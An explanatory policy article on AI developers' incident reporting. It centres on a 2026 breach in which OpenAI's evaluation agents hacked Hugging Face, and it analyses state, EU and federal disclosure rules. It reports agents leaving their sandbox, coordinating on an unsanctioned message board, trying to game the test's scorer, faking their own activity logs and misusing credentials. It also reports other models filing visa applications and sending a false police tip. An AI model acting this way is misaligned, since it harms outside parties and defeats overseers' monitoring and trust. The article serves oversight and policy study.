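# Should AI developers disclose their safety incident records and red-team findings?

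## What the records contain and who can see them

AI developers keep records of how their systems fail. Some are formal documents that staff write after an incident. Others are logs recorded while a system runs, which nobody may ever read. The records matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold for which companies count). These companies often use models internally that are more capable than any they sell, so when one of those models misbehaves, outsiders may find out late or not at all.

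A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. One of the better documented incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how good its models were at hacking. The models ran as agents, meaning each could use software tools and work through a long task without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but did not know who the attacker was, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not noticed the attack.

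### The kinds of record

An incident report records what the system did, what damage followed, when people noticed and what they changed. Security and safety teams usually draft it, often with lawyers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a report would need to contain for a reader to find the cause, including activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. These details matter because incidents that look alike can have different causes. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised purchase may have misunderstood its user or followed a malicious instruction planted in a web page.

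California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the Hugging Face breach fell within it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The record may be only an alert and a line on what the person on duty thought it meant, so a lot depends on that person recognising the danger. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, responded to the Hugging Face breach by urging developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, which suggests that not all developers do this consistently.

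A red-team finding is a weakness or dangerous capability found by people paid or invited to attack or stress-test a model. The red-teamers write up the finding and normally include the attack itself, since the developer has to reproduce the problem to fix it. Red-teamers also attack the safeguards around a model. In March 2026, METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

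Evaluation results are scores from planned tests, which company researchers or outside testers write up. The underlying records include the test's settings and a transcript of every attempt. The settings can change what the score means. In the July test, OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards its public products carry, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

Software writes the monitoring log as the system runs. For an agent, the log can include every command, every message and the chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. This is the most complete record and the hardest to use. The outside researchers who later studied the breach had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Public incident databases generally lack such material,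 as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, because their compilers work from what is already public.

The last type of record is the internal review, in which managers or a board committee judge how the company performed. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. An internal review can cover questions that a technical report leaves out, such as who decided to keep a test running.

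Developers condense all this into two main kinds of public document. A system card comes out with a model and summarises its tests and safeguards. It may report that red-teamers found a weakness without describing it. A risk report is a periodic account of the risks a developer's models pose, including models not yet released. METR has produced one that covers several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access these companies gave to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The *Frontier Risk Report* documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Readers outside those companies can read METR's description of the incidents but cannot see the underlying logs.

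### The possible readers

The team that ran the test or answered the alert sees the records first, and many records go no further. The next wider group is the company's whole staff. Arnold and Llerena noticed that employees of OpenAI and its competitors were among the people asking questions in public after the breach, so working at OpenAI evidently did not give employees all the answers they wanted. A union would have a standing claim to read the records on the workers' behalf. Without that, a worker alarmed by a record can raise it with a manager or become a whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person outside the usual chain of command.

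The records are also useful to other developers, who may be about to make the same mistake. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share some of this material through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the terms. Members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum wants developers to share near misses through voluntary channels like this one, and to limit formal reports to government to a tightly defined set of events.

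An independent investigation is an inquiry by people outside the developer who have access to its records. A regulator is also an outsider and has legal powers, but may receive little information. California gives developers 15 days to notify a state office of a critical safety incident, and KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, stressed that this is not the same as informing the public. Arnold and Llerena read the state laws as requiring little more than a date and a brief summary. A handful of outside investigators with access to a company's records can therefore see far more than a government office does.

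The people affected by an incident often need a small amount of information quickly. Hugging Face's users needed to know whether to replace their access tokens, and a description of the agents' training would not have helped them decide. The public is the largest group, and much of what it reads is second-hand. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), for example, is an entry in an incident monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds from news articles, and a program wrote the entry's summary.

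### Event, cause and raw record

"Disclosure" can mean announcing that an event happened, explaining its cause, or releasing the raw transcripts and logs. An announcement takes days, while METR estimates that fully investigating the cause could take weeks or months. The raw records are ready at once but are the riskiest to release, because they may contain trade secrets, working passwords, and true information that could help someone cause harm (an information hazard). The usual remedy is to redact this material before release.

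Hugging Face's own log was full of attack commands and stolen credentials. The company first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, which refused to process it. Its staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the credentials inside the company.

### The Hugging Face breach by date

OpenAI had recorded warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of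 an internal software server. It closed the gaps it knew of, told the server software's maker, JFrog, about a flaw on 6 July, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp that the message board existed or what it meant.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

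After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders investigated their own network. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Once the two companies compared records, it was fairly clear that OpenAI's agents were the attacker. The public did not yet know this. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that same day, did not identify the attacker.

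On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, and to "an even more capable pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary. The statement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". A week later, OpenAI corrected its description of the second model, calling it an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It added that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

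By late July the event was public and the culprit had been named, but the cause was still mostly guesswork. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem, and one of its writers, Adrien Carreira, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), though this was the victim's view of the event. Arnold and Llerena listed many open questions, including whether OpenAI had seen anything similar beforehand, which it had. Using what was public at the time, The Decoder put the gap between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. The gap is about eight weeks if counted from the late-May sighting.

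The message board became public on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and the one from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals, and OpenAI wrote in its report that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

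The August reports also changed the explanation. In July OpenAI had described the models as intent on stealing the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information on how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's figures help to explain why. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. This old evaluation result would not have obviously interested outsiders before the break-in, but it became evidence about the cause.

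The records reached different people at very different times:

| Record | Existed from | Early readers | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting of the message board | Late May | One OpenAI team | A brief mention on 26 August |
| Alert and responders' findings | 27 June | OpenAI's responders and on-call staff | A paragraph on 26 August |
| Security incident file | 5 July | OpenAI's responders; JFrog heard of the flaw on 6 July | A summary on 26 August |
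| Agents' transcripts and messages from the attack | 8 July | OpenAI; METR and Redwood researchers from 29 July | Excerpts and paraphrases on 26 August |
| Hugging Face's attack log | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | A notice on 16 July, a post-mortem in late July |
| OpenAI's review of its own response to such incidents | After the breach | OpenAI | Some early conclusions; the review was still going on 26 August |

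Even the fullest account omitted much of the raw record. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, except where the public version noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

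People disagree over who should read AI developers' incident records and red-team findings, and when. Supporters of publishing by default want developers to release them to everyone and justify whatever they hold back. Supporters of confidential reporting would send them to a government body or to other developers under a promise not to publish, often with a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from some penalties or lawsuits. Supporters of worker access would give developers' employees and their unions a right to read them, whether or not anyone outside the company does.

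## What the law requires developers to report

American law gives AI developers few duties to report incidents, and most of these require them to report to a government office rather than to the public. Congress has passed no law aimed specifically at frontier developers. They have no general duty to tell the public about a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to an explainer that CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, carried in September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have filled part of the gap with state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains that California acted first and its law inspired similar ones in the other two states.

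### California's four categories

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which the law sorts into four categories:

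1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

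The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

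These categories leave out many incidents. If a thief copied a model's weights and did nothing else with them, the first category would not require a report, because nobody would be hurt. The third category also would not apply if a developer lost control of a model that then wrecked another company's servers. Only the deception category can cover an event before it does harm, so most near misses fall outside the law.

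Most red-team findings also fall outside the reporting requirement. The law excludes deception found in evaluations designed to elicit it, which covers cases where red-teamers set out to make a model deceive its overseers and succeed. If a red-teamer discovers that a model can help design a weapon, that is a dangerous capability, but no incident has happened yet.

The bill was broader two months before it passed. A July draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), required developers to report theft of model weights even if no one was injured, loss of control if it damaged property, and deception even without a showing of catastrophic risk. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the committee's second analysis. They also cut the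 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Deadlines, secrecy and redaction

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

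SB 53 requires the state's form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The law does not require the developer to hand over logs or transcripts, or to explain the cause.

The public cannot read these reports because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The Legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The emergency office may share a report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first give serious weight to trade secrets and security.

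Each year, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Few companies train models of this size, so the office may have to be quite vague to keep them anonymous.

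The law requires developers to tell the public more about what they plan to do than about what has gone wrong. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card. Some red-team results may become public this way, but only in summary and only once the model is released.

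For models that stay inside the company, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and only staff in the office who need the information may see them. The July draft would have made developers publish the assessments.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check a redaction before publication. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in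 good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. The penalty clause covers large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

Three of the four categories clearly do not fit the breach, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the fourth category, deception, might fit. Arnold and Llerena based their doubts in July on this category, since the breach might satisfy each part of the definition but quite possibly not all of them together. Later evidence changes some of that analysis.

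To qualify, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought that passing a test with stolen information might count as deception, but that the agents might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. This more innocent reading is much harder to defend after METR's August report, which, according to a summary by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log misleads anyone who relies on it to monitor the system. OpenAI could still argue that deception requires intent, which is difficult to establish for an AI agent, and SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques".

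The breach also happened during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed its hacking test to produce an attack on a real company, let alone to see whether agents would deceive their developer. Mission Local left out this qualifier when it described the reportable incidents as ones that happen "outside of an evaluation". If officials read the law that way, developers would never have to report deception that occurs in testing, even if it was unexpected.

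The last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which is far from an event that kills or injures dozens of people. They also noted that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do if it misbehaves, so better hacking skills alone are not enough to meet this requirement.

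There is also a reasonable case that the incident meets the law's definition. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The incident also has to demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't have to cause one. An attack of this size that the developer failed to notice for days is at least some evidence of such a risk. Still, somebody would have to connect that conduct to a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the law doesn't explain how large an increase is "material". Based on what is now public, the incident appears to meet the other parts of the definition, so whether it qualifies depends on whether it demonstrated a material increase in risk.

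California's officials have taken the narrower view. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days later. In September, a spokesperson for the office likewise told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack.

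Lawmakers at the hearing were less comfortable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reported an incident or decided it had nothing to report, unless officials choose to comment.

The developer makes that decision first, using its own records. The 15 days also run from discovery, so the deadline doesn't apply to an incident the company fails to recognise. If the breach qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it found the Hugging Face credentials, the report was due by 4 August. If the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July already counted as discovery, the report was due by 20 July, before the public had heard of any OpenAI involvement. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards,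 because a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether deception took place or whether the risk has grown, yet reports are meant to prompt that kind of investigation.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 attached no catastrophic-risk condition to deception, so it would probably have required a report of the faked logs. Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach, though he wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said so. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover several later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

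The emergency office still has to decide how it will run the system. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that early choices, including how to handle incident information, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the emergency office, and two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

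### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. An incident that doesn't meet the definition in California therefore shouldn't meet it in the other two states, unless their officials or courts interpret it differently. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers much less time to report incidents than California's does.

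The European Union defines a serious incident more broadly. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the EU's counterpart to frontier models, and Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, but those that don't sign must still obey Article 55.

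| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four categories of critical safety incident, which Illinois also uses | The same four categories | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under Article 55; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
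| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary; individual reports stay confidential | An annual report by the office | No general duty to publish incident reports; Article 78 protects confidential information |

The Code's deadlines apply to a first report, which can be brief. Signatories must then send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California allows companies to submit a fuller account later but does not require it.

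The Hugging Face breach would probably fit the Code's cybersecurity category more easily than anything in SB 53. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and only one of the two models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale.

European reports are not much more open to the public. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Arnold and Llerena note that the same article lets the European Commission and member states share such information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement. An American agency could in principle learn about an American company's incident from European officials.

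Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a review of public information on 24 countries, up to the end of August 2026, for the World Internet Conference report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Federal law in the United States

Several older federal and state laws can apply to an AI incident, but they were written for other problems. Under securities rules, for example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. A near miss that alarms safety researchers but costs the company nothing may not qualify. The rule also doesn't bind privately held developers. *The Incident Report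 Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Anthropic would come under the rule once it becomes a public company.

All 50 states have breach-notification laws, with different requirements, and some federal laws cover particular industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws require a company that suffers a breach to notify people if certain types of their personal information are exposed. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may therefore have to notify people while the agent's developer does not.

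The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as concealing known dangers or making false claims about safeguards. The Justice Department can bring fraud and hacking cases. These powers discourage companies from lying about incidents, but they don't create a system for reporting them. CNA concluded that a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

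Some members of Congress want to change this. In the House, Representative Moran has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. CNA describes federal legislation that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Such a law would cover the warning signs that SB 53 misses. Senators are considering a different approach that would require developers to show they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could demand evidence of those steps. These were still proposals when CNA published its explainer in mid-September.

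### The White House's demand

On 9 October 2026, before Congress acted, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. The Force is a White House task force on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". It said the process was "not optional" in the statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

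Anthropic had just told the government about incidents it discovered in late September. In the most awkward one, a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Officials said they had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised their systems.

It isn't clear what legal force the demand has. The task force's statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but cited no statute. It did not define an incident or specify a penalty, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear how the demand would be enforced. The task force went further than any of the state laws on publicity, saying it had told Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". It also demanded disclosure from companies in general, but did not specify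 who should receive it.

"Immediately" is also hard to apply, because the delay can be counted from the incident or from its detection. In another of the incidents, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, this happened in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Under a rule that starts at detection, the delay would be a week or two, because most of the two months passed before Anthropic detected the incident.

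At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building its reporting system.

### The voluntary federal practices

On 16 October, the government's standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a more precise but voluntary standard. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

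The document defines a "control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an agent misbehaves because someone planted a malicious instruction in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

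The Hugging Face breach fits this definition because the agents broke through the limits on their task, and neither OpenAI nor any outsider had told them to attack a real company. Unlike SB 53, the definition does not require anyone to prove deception, injury or catastrophic risk. The agents' message board would probably count too, at least as a near miss, since OpenAI had not approved it.

The reporting practices also reach more people. A summary by a law firm, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, describes what they ask of developers:

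- Tell every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding there.
- Meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.
- Explain the agent's unsanctioned actions in these voluntary reports, as well as any system it compromised.
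- Share information with the public.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the last of these as sharing details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. This gives developers considerable discretion to decide what is appropriate.

The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did, including its reasoning and the actions the system blocked. SB 53's only comparable record-keeping rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents, so a developer could comply with it fully and still have no useful log of an incident.

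Developers may face some pressure to adopt the practices even without a new law. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also advises companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege can protect the results. Companies that do this may document their failures more thoroughly but share those accounts with fewer people.

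MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction rather than hacking. NIST also plans to study what AI incident reports should contain.

Under California's SB 53, federal guidance could become binding on developers who choose to follow it. The state's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules if its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose the federal version and then broke it would violate California law.

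## The case for publishing by default

Advocates of publishing by default start from how little outsiders know. A frontier developer can see what its unreleased models do, how often they exceed their limits and how its staff react, while everyone else mostly sees what the developer decides to release. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who both write on AI governance, have argued that careful regulation is "simply impossible" under these conditions, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

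Supporters also argue that people who face a risk without consenting to it have a right to know about it, and that the developer should have to justify whatever it withholds. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its hacking test, but its staff had to contain the attack. Arnold and Llerena make the weaker claim that when an industry can seriously harm others, the government and the public have an interest in learning about its high-risk events.

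Finally, insiders may miss or excuse their own errors. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". In 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Transformer suggested that outside experts might have spotted the problem, though nobody can know.

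The Hugging Face breach is better evidence, because outside researchers corrected OpenAI's first account of its agents' goals. But OpenAI had invited those researchers in, so their finding supports outside scrutiny more than it supports publication.

### Why developers don't volunteer enough

Developers already publish a lot voluntarily, but they can stop whenever they like. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argue that Google's promise set no deadline, but Transformer points out that for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

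Openness can also depend on which employees stay. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people from its safety teams, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it still supports outside evaluation. Whoever is right, OpenAI chose to let outside researchers study the breach and could refuse next time.

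The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies will disclose information without being forced to. Suppose a seller can prove how good its product is, and buyers know that it has the proof. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the worst, because a seller with good news would have shared it.

Suppose everyone knows that five developers have each had one incident. The incidents have severity scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the worst. Any developer can prove its score by publishing its records, and none can fake them. If a developer stays silent, outsiders assume its score is the average for all the silent developers.

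Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and outsiders assign each silent developer the average score of the silent group. If all five stay silent, each gets a 3. The developers at 1 and 2 would look better if they published, so they do. The other three now average 4, so the developer at 3 publishes. The last two average 4.5, so the developer at 4 publishes as well. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

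In 1985, Ronald Dye showed why this can break down. In his model, investors can't tell whether a manager has received any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

If we add five developers that had no incident, each deserves a score of 0 but can't prove it. If all ten stay silent, the average is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. The developer at 1 still gains by publishing. The remaining nine then average 14 ÷ 9, or about 1.6, so the developer at 2 would only make itself look worse by publishing. It stays silent, as do those at 3, 4 and 5. The developer with the worst incident gets a 1.6 when it deserves a 5. The five with no incident also get a 1.6, because no one can tell them apart from the four that are hiding incidents.

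Less stays hidden when incidents are more common. If there were two clean developers instead of five, the silent group's average would be higher, so the developer at 2 would publish too. The developers at 3, 4 and 5 would still keep quiet.

The industry looks more like Dye's model. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not, but they may still have had some. By Dye's reasoning, outsiders should trust these companies a little less than if they had proved they had no failures, but outsiders can't tell which ones are hiding something. Mission Local has since reported incidents at Meta.

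A developer that discloses no incidents may also have failed to look for them, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that had none. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on the test that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

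OpenAI's own disclosures fit the theory only loosely. On 20 July it disclosed a milder incident, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A day later it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which it had only just discovered, so the timing is not evidence of hiding. The security incident of 5 July is stronger evidence of hiding, because OpenAI knew about it and told the public nothing until August, though it may simply have thought the incident was over.

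The example leaves out a risk of being candid. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. After OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama subpoenaed the company for information including the names of employees who had raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Another developer could reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer.

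A legal duty on every developer would change these incentives. Each company would have to publish its incidents or sign a statement that it had none, and someone would need the power to check the statement and penalise a false one. A developer with a good record could then prove it, at least roughly, and one with a bad record could no longer go unnoticed among the others.

### The questions outsiders asked about the breach

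OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave only an outline of the breach, and outsiders soon asked for more detail. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, wanted to know how alarming the event was and, in Arnold and Llerena's summary, asked how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, what instructions and incentives they had, how far the models differed from public ones, and how hard it was to stop them. The answers matter because agents that broke through weak barriers under heavy pressure to succeed would be less worrying than agents that broke through strong barriers with little encouragement.

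*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, by the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026), includes other people's questions. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether a lead agent had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions and said the company was still investigating.

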